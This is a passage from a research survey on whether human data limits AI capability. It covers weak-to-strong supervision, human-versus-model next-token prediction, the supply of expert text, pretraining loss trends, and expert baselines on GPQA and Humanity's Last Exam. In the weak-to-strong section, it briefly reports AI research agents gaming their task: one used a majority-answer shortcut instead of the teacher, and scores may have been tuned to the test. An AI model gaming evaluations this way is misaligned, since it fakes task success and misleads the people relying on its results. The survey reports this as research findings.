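The improvement on language questions came from an extra training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's. For chess, the small model taught a slightly larger one, which taught a larger one, and so on up to the full-sized student. Neither method worked on every task. The poor results on preferences matter most for post-training, since developers use models that predict preferences to score answers. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human ratings will probably scale poorly to superhuman models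 unless the methods improve.

Students also learned their teachers' mistakes. On the preference task, students much more capable than their teachers often improved at first and then got worse before they had seen every example once. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to learn them.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student model can become more accurate than the labels it learns from. In its example, a student at 60% accuracy learns from a teacher at 70% and ends up at 75%. The paper attributes this gain to the two models having different knowledge, which lets the student add the teacher's knowledge to its own.

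The student's own knowledge is also the main reason to be cautious about applying these results to the human-data ceiling. Before the weak teacher trained them, all of the students had already learned from a vast amount of human text, which probably included questions like those in the tests. Burns and colleagues call this "pretraining leakage" and partly addressed it with images. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label pictures for newer models that had learned from images without any labels. These students still did much better than AlexNet, but they too had learned a great deal before the teaching began. The experiments therefore show that weak supervision in post-training doesn't necessarily limit a model to the supervisor's level, but not that pretraining on human text gives a model abilities beyond those of the people who wrote it.

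A model that imitates weak chess players may encode considerably more knowledge of the game than its moves show. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a network that predicts the moves of players at a chosen rating. They selected over a million positions in which it blundered when set to the lowest rating but found the best move when set to a high one. Simple classifiers could read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal states with about 96% accuracy, whatever the rating setting. Retraining only the output layer raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%. The experiment does not show a model outperforming the players it learned from, because Maia-2 could already solve these positions at its highest setting.

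### Later attempts to close the gap

Progress on weak-to-strong training was uneven after 2023. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, tested several modifications to the method. Only one, a version of the confidence term, showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

AI agents produced a much larger gain in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 try to improve a student with 4 billion parameters, taught by a model an eighth of its size. The student again had to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

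The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and saw a score each time, so some of that gain may come from tuning to the test. They also looked for shortcuts. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and stopped using the teacher. The researchers disqualified such entries. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also reports how the methods performed on other tasks, which is a better check. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on code. Another of the top methods recovered 75% on mathematics but made the student worse on code, because it relied on the student's initial judgements, which were much poorer there.

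Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model. The method estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong and gives more weight to the student's own judgement in those cases. It had recovered 78% of the gap with the small models, but on Sonnet 4 it improved the score by only half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they drew out too little of Sonnet 4's knowledge because they collected its initial judgements by making it choose between two answers with no room to reason.

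## Measuring language models against people at next-token prediction

Pretraining directly trains one ability, predicting the next token of a text. People can attempt the same task by reading the start of a web page and guessing what comes next. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues ran two such experiments for *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), mostly while working at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They revised their analysis in 2024.

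### Guessing the next token

The first experiment was an online game. A player saw part of a random passage from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and entered the token they thought most likely to come next. The website then revealed the real token, and the player guessed the one after it. Sixty people played, for $30 an hour. Some were staff or advisers of the lab and the others came from a Facebook group. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right.

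On the same text, OpenAI's GPT-3, a model from 2020 with 175 billion parameters, got 56% right. GPT-Neo-125M, an open model less than a thousandth of that size, scored higher than each of the 60 players.

An earlier neuroscience study by Goldstein and colleagues found a smaller gap in the same direction. On a podcast transcript, the pooled guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2, a model from 2019.

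### Estimating human perplexity

The share of correct guesses leaves out most of what a model learns, because the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary and training rewards it for getting those probabilities right. Perplexity measures this directly:

$$\text{perplexity}=2^{L}$$

Here $L$ is the pretraining loss in bits, calculated with base-2 logarithms instead of natural ones. Suppose a predictor gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The penalties are 1, 2 and 3 bits, so the average is 2 and the perplexity is $2^2=4$. On average, the predictor is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better. If the predictor had given the third token a probability of 1/1024, the penalty for that token would be 10 bits and the perplexity would be about 20, so a single confident mistake can raise perplexity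 sharply.

Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities for each token. Shlegeris and colleagues therefore asked people to compare two tokens at a time, which is enough in principle. Write $h(y\mid c)$ for the probability that a person gives to the true token $y$ after the context $c$. Since all the probabilities add up to 1,

$$h(y\mid c)=\left(\sum_{x}\frac{h(x\mid c)}{h(y\mid c)}\right)^{-1}$$

If only three tokens were possible, and a person thought the two wrong ones were half and a quarter as likely as the true one, the person's probability for the true token would be $1/(1+0.5+0.25)$, or about 57%.

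With a full vocabulary the sum has 50,000 terms, but a few likely tokens make up most of it. The researchers used GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters, to propose likely alternatives, and they corrected for how often it would propose each one. A player saw up to 120 tokens of text and two candidates for the next token, one real and one from GPT-2 small, and chose one of eleven probabilities between 1% and 99%. A player who believed that GPT-2 small's proposals were as good as the real text might have answered 50% every time, so the scoring rule rewarded players for reporting how likely each token was in itself. The estimate uses 1,640 comparisons and assumes that everybody has the same probabilities in mind. That assumption is plainly false, but it is hard to avoid with so few answers per question.

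By this estimate, people did worse than GPT-2 small. The first published version of the results, which appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, reported that people did worse than even a toy model with two layers.

The method introduces errors in both directions. With few samples, it makes any predictor that differs from GPT-2 small look better than it is, which favours people. But it also penalises people who are bad at putting numbers on their beliefs. One reader of the LessWrong post scored 747 points on a set of 40 questions, just behind a 12-layer model's 755, and reported losing the most ground by confusing 1% with 10%. That is a calibration error, and is weak evidence of how well the person knows English. The first experiment is better evidence because it avoids this problem by having players only name a token.

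### Practice, odd tokens and web trivia

Several commenters on the LessWrong post thought the comparison was unfair. One pointed out that when people call a Go program superhuman, they compare it with players who trained for years and were selected through competition from a large population. Nobody has trained for years at guessing tokens. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which takes about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%, no better than the rest, which rules out quick improvement. Shlegeris and colleagues acknowledge that some people might beat GPT-2 small or GPT-Neo-1.3B with enough practice, but they think it very unlikely that even the best could beat much larger models.

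Another commenter took the objection further, arguing that the brain may predict words very well while we read, even if we can't turn those predictions into answers in a strange computer game. He compared it to connecting GPT-3 to a robot body and judging its language ability by how well it worked the mouse. Others replied that what counts is what each side can do in practice. One granted that a calculator and a person don't compete at arithmetic on equal terms, but pointed out that people use calculators anyway. The first commenter may well be right about the brain, but the second view seems right for the question of a ceiling, because people haven't set a standard with an ability they cannot use.

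A larger problem was that tokens are often fragments of words, and the players had not studied how GPT-2 divides text. When the researchers kept only the 62% of tokens that were whole words, the gap between people and models shrank considerably. They could not tell whether this was because the fragments had confused people or because the filter also removed many rare names, whose frequencies models learn well. Roger wrote in the comments that the original results had been slightly overstated, particularly about GPT-2 small, but that he was still confident people predict much worse than even the smallest models in practical use.

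Much of the game also depends on predicting details that hardly matter to a reader. In one example, a local news story from Maggie Valley, North Carolina, reaches the words "The marketing director for the", and the player has to choose between "Prairie" and "Hay". Knowing that the town is in Haywood County helps more than skill in reasoning or writing. Another player guessed "deserved" where the writer had put "earned", and "drive" instead of "dedication". Both guesses count as errors, though either would have made good prose.

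The models might have had another advantage, since some of the test pages could have been in their training data. To check, the researchers compared the models' scores on passages from the training and held-out parts of the Pile, the dataset that three of the models had trained on. Accuracy differed by at most 0.2 percentage points, so memorised pages are unlikely to explain the result.

### The claim that people score 12

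For a while, a widely quoted comparison suggested that people were better than GPT-3 at predicting text. In a 2020 presentation, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro reported a perplexity of about 12 for people and 20.5 for GPT-3 (lower is better). Participants in a LessWrong discussion, *Where is human level on text prediction*, noticed that the two numbers came from different collections of text.

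The human figure has a worse problem, which is that Shen and colleagues (2017) extrapolated it from ratings of sentences and never asked anyone to predict a word. They had people rate sentences from 0 ("clearly inhuman") to 3 ("clearly human") and divided the number of 3s by the number of 0s. They then fitted a cubic curve relating this ratio to the perplexity of the language models of the time, and extended the curve to the ratio for human writing. The best of those models was a small network of an older type, and the ratio for human writing was far outside the range of the data. A cubic curve can be badly wrong outside the range it was fitted to, so Shlegeris and colleagues are right to reject the number.

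Claude Shannon's estimate from around 1950, which is harder to dismiss, implies a human perplexity of between 7 and 60 per token, lower than the LessWrong team found. But Shannon's two subjects, his wife Mary and the engineer Bernard Oliver, may have been better or more practised than the LessWrong team's players, and their text came from a biography of Jefferson. Matthew Barnett, a commenter, pointed to a later study that had subjects bet on each next letter of Shannon's text and produced a higher estimate, in line with the LessWrong team's.

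### Evidence from reading speed

Psycholinguists, who study how the mind handles language, have reached a similar conclusion without asking people to guess. People take longer to read words they did not expect. Researchers measure reading times by tracking eye movements or by having readers press a key to reveal each word. They then use a language model to calculate each word's surprisal, $-\log p$ of the word given the words before it, and test how much surprisal helps to explain the reading times after controlling for factors such as word length and frequency.

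This method avoids two of the objections above, because adults have decades of practice at reading and see ordinary words.

Until about 2022, models that predicted text better also explained reading times better. In studies since then, the relationship has reversed. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, argue that newer models explain reading times worse because they predict upcoming words much better than readers do, including words that slow people down.

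Oh and Linzen trace the difference to two kinds of memory. The first is knowledge from training. A model will expect "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", while many readers never knew the fact or have forgotten it. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Meta's Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion. The mismatch between models' predictions and people's reading times is large for proper names, and it is worse for larger models. The second is memory of the text itself. When a passage repeats, a trained model can give the repeated words probabilities close to 1, but people predict them much less accurately. Oh and Linzen call this evidence preliminary because most of it comes from studies that used ordinary texts and didn't vary what readers knew or had to remember.

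*The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) reports that leaked test passages are not the reason surprisal from larger models predicts human reading times more poorly. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports the same pattern in brain scans.

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose instead that reading times mostly reflect simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the word before. The eye usually spends less than a quarter of a second on a word, which leaves little time to work out what the whole passage implies. In their data, these two measures tracked reading times better than statistics over longer sequences did. Pythia, a family of research models, matched human reading best after about 2 billion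 of its 300 billion training tokens, around the point where its predictions most resembled simple word-pair and word-triple counts.

If they are right, reading times show what people expect in the first instant, not everything they could predict. A poor fit would then be weak evidence that models out-predict a reader who stops to think. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) adds to this doubt. It found that predictions taken from the inner layers of large models, before the computation had finished, fitted human reading as well as or better than the predictions of small models. On one collection of stories, predictions from the first fifth of the layers improved the fit more than three times as much as predictions from the last fifth. So large models have not simply become unlike people. *The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo,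 2026) found a related but small effect: people read a word more slowly if a model's prediction of that word settles late in its layers.

People's considered guesses also show a different trend. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compared language models' predictions with the next words people had typed for 3,085 unfinished sentences, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". Larger Pythia models matched these answers better than smaller ones. The match was still rough, and the model typically gave a probability of only about 25% to a word that three in four people had typed.

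Typed answers are a coarse record of what people expected. In *Clozing the Gap*, Nair and Oh (2026) found that GPT-2 small explained reading times better than people's typed guesses did on four of six measures. This advantage disappeared when they estimated GPT-2's probabilities from only as many sampled words as there were human answers. This supports the commenter who suspected that people predict better than they can report.

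The reading studies make it less likely that the guessing game gave misleading results only because its players were new to it, but they don't prove on their own that models predict text better than people.

### A lead that GPT-2 already had

Years ago, language models surpassed people at next-token prediction, the task they are pretrained on, and they kept improving. Human performance is therefore not a ceiling on this task, and a model trained on human text can beat people on at least one task.

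This result is less surprising than it sounds. Beating people at next-token prediction is different from writing better than the people who wrote the web pages, who knew what they meant to say and weren't predicting anyone's next word. Every page also contains the token that actually came next, so a program can score predictions immediately, trillions of times over. Silver and Sutton expect models to surpass people first on tasks that can be scored this way, so this evidence doesn't contradict their version of the ceiling.

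Barnett argues that if engineers trained a robot to play tennis by having it predict how human players move, most people would say it had reached human level when it could play as well as a person, not when it could predict an expert's next muscle movement. Shlegeris and colleagues note that people write more coherent text than GPT-2 even though GPT-2 predicts text better. A writer needs only one reasonable way to continue, while a predictor has to spread its capacity over every way the text might go, including wording choices that don't change the meaning.

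One participant in the 2020 discussion had worried that predicting web text as well as a person does might require human-level general intelligence. He reasoned that if GPT-3 already predicted better than people, that idea was false, and GPT-3's successors might keep large blind spots. GPT-3 did turn out to predict better while being far below experts at mathematics and programming, so he was right that the idea was false. But GPT-3's lack of expert skill doesn't show that later models will also lack it. Further falls in pretraining loss, like those since February 2026, widen a lead that models already had when they were poor at professional work, so the lead by itself does not show where their performance at that work will level off.

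## How much expert-level text exists and whether it caps pretrained models

Language models could stop improving at professional work because experts have written too little for them to learn from. Most web text is about ordinary things. If the best engineers, doctors and lawyers write only a small fraction of it and leave out much of what they know, a model could keep getting better at predicting web pages without approaching their skill.

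The argument about what experts leave out of their writing is harder to answer than the argument about quantity. A research paper usually reports the experiment that worked and omits the ones that failed. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse but be unable to write down how. A contract may make full sense only to the lawyers who remember the phone calls that led to it. More published text of the same kind won't supply what is missing. In Cunningham's model, an AI that learns from an incomplete record can do worse than the person who wrote it.

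Specialists write most of the text about their own subjects, so it matters less that expert text is a small share of all text. There may still be too little text on a specialist subject for a model to learn from.

### How much text there is

The standard estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. In the first version of *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos and colleagues forecast that developers would use up high-quality text, such as books and scientific papers, before 2026. In their 2024 revision, they estimate the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expect the largest training sets to reach the size of the stock between 2026 and 2032. They chose a later date partly because other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can train models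 as well as curated collections do, and that developers can train on the same text several times.

Researchers working on the data shortage in 2026 still rely on that revision. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) cites it and argues that computing power is no longer the main bottleneck. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) put the training data for today's largest models at hundreds of trillions of tokens, which would already be within Epoch's range.

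None of these figures gives the share of text written at expert level. The nearest measurement comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. In 2024 its researchers had a language model grade a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a classifier on the grades, and kept the pages that scored 3 or more. That left 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens, about 9%. But the grading instructions favoured grade-school and middle-school material, so the 9% is the share of web text that is educational, and the expert share could be far smaller. As a rough guide, if researchers have published 100 million papers averaging 8,000 words, those papers would total about a trillion tokens, or a third of one percent of Epoch's stock.

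### Rare subjects and missing ones

Language models are less accurate on facts that rarely appear in their training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer of each question in a trivia test. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% right when there were around ten such documents and over 55% when there were ten thousand. To test whether frequency was the cause, they deleted relevant documents and retrained a smaller model, and its accuracy on the affected questions fell. Letting a model look up documents while answering weakened the effect, so rarity should limit an assistant with a search tool less than it limits a pretrained model on its own.

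Skills can also depend on how often terms appear in the training text. Razeghi and colleagues (2022) tested open GPT-style models on arithmetic and found that accuracy was in some cases over 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of terms than for the rarest tenth.

Neither study shows what happens when a skill is missing altogether, because it is very hard to establish what a web-scale collection leaves out. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) solved this by deliberately removing concepts, facts and vocabulary taught after fifth grade from a collection of web pages, which left 88 billion tokens of material suitable for American elementary schools. They trained a model with 5 billion parameters on this material and, for comparison, a twin on unfiltered pages. When they asked what Schrödinger's cat is, the restricted model answered that it is "a cat with two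 faces".

They also trained restricted models with 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters and tested all three sizes on school mathematics problems. The bigger models did much better on material up to fifth grade and somewhat better on grades six and seven, whose problems overlap with elementary arithmetic. On eighth-grade problems, size made essentially no difference. Even with 1,024 attempts at each of those problems, the 5-billion-parameter model solved fewer than half as many as the same-sized model trained on unfiltered data. Reinforcement learning improved it only modestly beyond fifth grade, and practising on harder questions helped no more than practising on elementary ones. Worked examples in the prompt did not supply the missing skills either.

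If elementary-school pages can stand in for all human knowledge, this is direct experimental support for a ceiling set by the training text. The comparison is imperfect because the filter removed notation such as quadratic expressions, so the model may not have understood what some of the harder problems were asking, whereas a frontier model can understand the statement of an unsolved problem. Li and colleagues also limit their conclusion to the amounts of post-training they tried, on a model that is tiny by current standards.

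*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) states the same ceiling as a general rule. Its evidence is a pretrained model that matched the reasoning performance of o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model, after fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples. A thousand examples can hardly teach reasoning from nothing, so the inference that pretraining had already supplied most of it seems right. The paper then concludes that no amount of post-training can elicit an ability that pretraining never provided. That doesn't follow, because bringing out an existing ability with a little training is weak evidence about what a very large amount of trial and error might add.

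Results from thousands of open models suggest that whether pretrained models hit a cap depends on the kind of task. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, plotted test scores against the computing power used in pretraining and fitted a curve below which 98% of the models should fall. Between mid-2022 and March 2025, this curve barely moved on four of six tests, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, a broad academic exam. It kept rising on hard competition mathematics. Pretrained models were already close to the curve on MMLU-Pro but well below it on mathematics.

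Post-training therefore seems to add a lot to mathematical problem-solving and little to knowledge, as one would expect if models have to learn facts from text. For pretraining runs of $10^{24}$ operations, the estimated limit was 42% on GPQA and 56% on MMLU-Pro. But larger runs had higher limits, so these limits don't come from the expertise of the people who wrote the text.

### What filtering can do

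Keeping only the better pages helps, at least in small models. When the Hugging Face researchers trained a model with under 2 billion parameters on their educational selection instead of the unselected pages, its score rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

Patel and Han compared the gains from better data with those from better model designs. They took a public collection of text and a public training recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the computing power needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, while newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection held only about 9 billion tokens, from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later collections drew on scrapes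 of the whole web, and some used classifiers trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

These gains may shrink as models grow. Patel and Han suggest that a small network has to be selective about what it stores, while a large one can store nearly everything and still separate the signal from the noise. *LittleLearner* offers some support for this. At 0.6 billion parameters, the restricted model beat its unfiltered counterpart on elementary mathematics, apparently because none of its capacity was taken up by algebra or calculus. The advantage disappeared at larger sizes.

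Filtering also shrinks the supply of text. Patel and Han point out that a developer who filters heavily has to train on the remaining text dozens of times, and that this works less well than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. The problem is worse for frontier models, because developers train them on up to 100 times as much text as would be optimal for the training budget alone, in order to get smaller models that are cheaper to run.

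### Buying, generating and repeating text

Developers can pay specialists to write down what the web lacks, but only in small quantities. If 10,000 specialists each wrote 1,000 words a day for 250 days, they would produce about 3.3 billion tokens, or 0.02% of what Meta used for Llama 3. Bought text therefore cannot replace the web in pretraining, but small amounts can improve a model substantially in post-training. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this material to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. The contractors were not specialists, and the training probably changed how the model answered more than what it knew.

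An hour of an expert's time can produce more training feedback if the expert writes a scoring guide, a list of what a good answer to a question must contain, because a model can use it to grade thousands of attempts. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) reports that training a model with such guides raised scores on medical questions by up to about 30%, in relative terms, compared with training on a single overall grade. A language model drafted the guides from reference answers, so the result is stronger evidence for the format than for the value of expert labour. A guide also rewards only what its author thought to list, so training is still limited by what people can recognise in a good answer.

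Generated text costs far less than either. *RePro* (2025) trains a model to rewrite web pages and rewards it for quality and faithfulness to the original. Small models trained partly on the rewritten pages scored 4.7% to 14% higher, in relative terms, than models trained only on the originals. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* also rewards its generator for text that is useful to the particular model in training, so that the same human pages keep yielding new training text. The paper calls grounding in the source essential. But a faithful rewrite cannot add facts or failed experiments that the source left out.

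Without that grounding, quality can collapse. *RePro* cites experiments in which successive models, each trained on its predecessor's output, degenerated rapidly. One explanation is that rare knowledge drops out. Suppose one document in a thousand contains a certain fact, and a model reproduces this frequency exactly. If a developer generates a thousand documents, the chance that none of them contains the fact is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. In that case, a model trained only on those documents cannot learn it. Much specialist knowledge is similarly rare. An outside check helps a great deal with errors, as AlphaProof's proof checker did, but most professional writing has no such checker.

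The simplest way to deal with scarce text is to repeat it in training. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text, and that the benefit of further passes eventually fell to zero. With four passes, a trillion tokens of research papers would be about as useful as nearly four trillion tokens of new text, which is still small compared with the rest of the web.

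Patel and Han did not test generated text. They warn that if it helps little, the main driver of pretraining progress will stall, because nobody is producing another internet's worth of text, but they say they have no active reason to expect this.

### The record of pretraining loss

If expert text were running out and nothing could replace it, pretraining loss should level off. The best public test is the record Pachocki published in November 2026, which covers 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. In a conversation excerpted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, OpenAI staff say they like this kind of test because they know the code is not on the web, so a model can't do well by memorising it.

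Cotra and Denain of METR, which measures AI capabilities, fitted two straight lines to the perplexity record, with the break in February 2026. The slopes of 0.022 and 0.156 a year mean that perplexity was falling by about 2% a year before the break and about 14% a year after it. The second slope is about seven times the first, but this ratio depends on the choice of fit, and METR's range is roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

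Mowshowitz lists several doubts about the data. The test sample is small, as OpenAI admits, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the same code splits into fewer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and the loss per token rises without any change in skill. That could make the early years look flatter than they were, but a change in 2024 would not explain a break in 2026.

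The break may not mark a new pace of discovery either. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated improvements and used computing power that was already available for them. The fast decline might then be temporary, but the flat years before it would have had nothing to do with a shortage of human text.

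Anthropic's record supports the same conclusion. Its loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat, and Anthropic's also seems to have fallen faster since then, though less clearly than OpenAI's, as METR notes in an update that Techkoll describes. The two companies use different test data, so their loss levels aren't comparable. But both had access to much the same public web, and if they had exhausted it, Anthropic's loss should have flattened too. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) adds that an unreleased Anthropic model from November shows another sharp drop in loss, and that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, less than outsiders often assume.

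So pretraining had not hit a wall by late 2026, though generated text may have helped to carry it that far.

### Why lower loss on code is not expert skill

A model that gets ever better at predicting OpenAI's code may still not program better than the people who wrote it, since a perfect score would only make it a perfect imitator of them, including their bad habits. As with web pages, much of what the model has to predict is trivial, such as how a team names its variables or orders its files. The loss also doesn't measure whether the model's own code will run. Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, so they might improve more on this test than elsewhere. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found little sign of that in 19 open models, whose losses on code, web text and miscellaneous data correlated strongly.

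Models with the same loss can also have very different abilities. GPT-4o and o3, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length, had roughly equal pretraining losses, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Conversely, Techkoll reports that two broad capability indexes show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long output to work through a problem, and that progress in this can raise test scores with little change in loss.

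Ivanov estimated how much of the progress comes from outside pretraining by fitting the open models' scores on one of those indexes to their loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. The data cover only 18 months, and he is unsure whether the result holds for closed models. If it does, a shortage of expert text that stopped all progress in pretraining would slow the improvement of finished systems by about half.

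## Graduate-level exams and breadth beyond any one person

Exam scores can compare a model's skill with an expert's more directly than pretraining loss can, provided that experts have taken the exam too. Developers often quote scores from three hard exams. GPQA has a fairly good human baseline, FrontierMath has a rough one, and Humanity's Last Exam has none, although the press often quotes a human score for it.

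### GPQA and its two kinds of human

In late 2023, researchers at New York University and Anthropic published GPQA, a set of four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were pursuing a PhD wrote the questions. Other specialists in the same field then tried to answer them, as did skilled outsiders who had or were pursuing a PhD in a different field. The questions were meant to be "Google-proof", which means that outsiders should fail even with more than 30 minutes of unrestricted web access, according to the leaderboard site Steel.dev.

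The specialists got 65% right and the outsiders 34%, where guessing would give 25%. Leaving out the clear mistakes that specialists recognized once they knew the answers raises their score to 74%. This corrected figure is a better estimate of what the specialists knew, but it favors them in a comparison with models, whose scores get no such correction.

Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, and many comparisons mix up the two sets. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, for example, gives the 65% as the expert score on Diamond. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, has collected the figures that do belong to Diamond:

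| Who answered | Wider GPQA set | Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the original study | 65% (74% corrected) | 81.2% |
| Specialists whom OpenAI recruited later | – | 69.7% |
| Skilled outsiders with web access | 34% | 21.9% |

On Diamond, the outsiders did worse than chance because the researchers favoured questions on which specialists agreed and most outsiders failed when they picked the subset. This selection also raised the original specialists' score, so the 69.7% from new people is probably the fairer baseline.

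GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% in December 2024. Steel.dev lists a lower score for o3, 83.4%, which is still above every expert figure in the table. Models thus passed the specialists within about 13 months of the exam's release. In September 2026, OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* gave that model's score as 96.0%, and LLM Reference lists an October run in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached 96.4%. That is about seven wrong answers out of 198, and LabIndex cites an estimate that around 8% of the questions may be invalid. By then the exam no longer separated the best models. On 1 September, the top three models in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* came from three different companies and scored within one percentage point of each other.

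This is good evidence against a ceiling at the ability of the average author, and fairly good evidence against one at the ability of the typical specialist. The questions have been public since 2023, so some models may have seen them in training, but the lead over the specialists is now 15 to 26 points. The evidence about the best specialists is much weaker, because the study reports its experts' average score, and individual scores can vary widely. On the MATH problems, for example, a PhD student and an Olympiad medallist scored 50 points apart.

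### Humanity's Last Exam and the 90% figure

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, built Humanity's Last Exam to replace tests that models had saturated. They describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, 2026). Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions wrote questions, with a prize pool of $500,000 to attract good ones. One question asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports, and another requires translating a Palmyrene inscription on a Roman tombstone.

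Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models, and the organisers rejected questions the models got right. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong. Expert reviewers and organisers cut these to a public set of 2,500, plus a private set. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam.

Because of this filter, the first scores were bound to be low: GPT-4o got 2.7% and o1 got 8.0%. These scores show that the filter worked, but they are a poor measure of how far those models were from expert level. Later scores are more informative, since the organisers didn't select questions against later models. GPT-5 reached 25.3% in 2025. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, reported 38.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in January 2026, and the record was 48.4% by mid-February. In September, OpenAI listed 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra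 and 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The last two models could use tools, so their scores are hard to compare with the earlier ones.

Nobody knows whether 65% is above or below the human level. The *Nature* article refers to an "expert human frontier", but its main text reports no human score. The reviewers judged the questions and their worked solutions, which is different from sitting the exam.

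Even so, many articles say that experts score about 90%. The number appeared at least as early as 1 August 2025, in Bronsdon's *Why AI Still Score Low on Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a post on the blog of Galileo, a company that sells tools for testing AI. Bronsdon attributes it to "the benchmark's research findings" but gives no data. The post also contradicts itself about the models, putting the best of them below 30% in one place and GPT-4 and Claude above 80% on identical questions in another. In October, Laurent's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) repeated the 90% and cited Galileo. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) then told a much larger audience that experts score around 90% in their own domains, without citing a source. Another page from IntuitionLabs, which Laurent runs, acknowledges that the *Nature* study contains no directly measured overall human score.

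The 90% figure may not have originated in Galileo's post. It may come from confusion with MMLU, where expert accuracy was estimated at 89.8%, but that is a guess. The 90% should not serve as a baseline until specialists in each subject have answered the questions without seeing the solutions.

### FrontierMath and a 4.5-hour competition

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of unpublished mathematics problems. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the model can run Python code while it works and must submit a short program that returns the answer. A computer then checks the answer, which is often a whole number. Tiers 1 to 3 contain 295 problems, and Tier 4 contains 43 exceptionally difficult ones. These totals date from June 2026, when Epoch AI released a new version that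 addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

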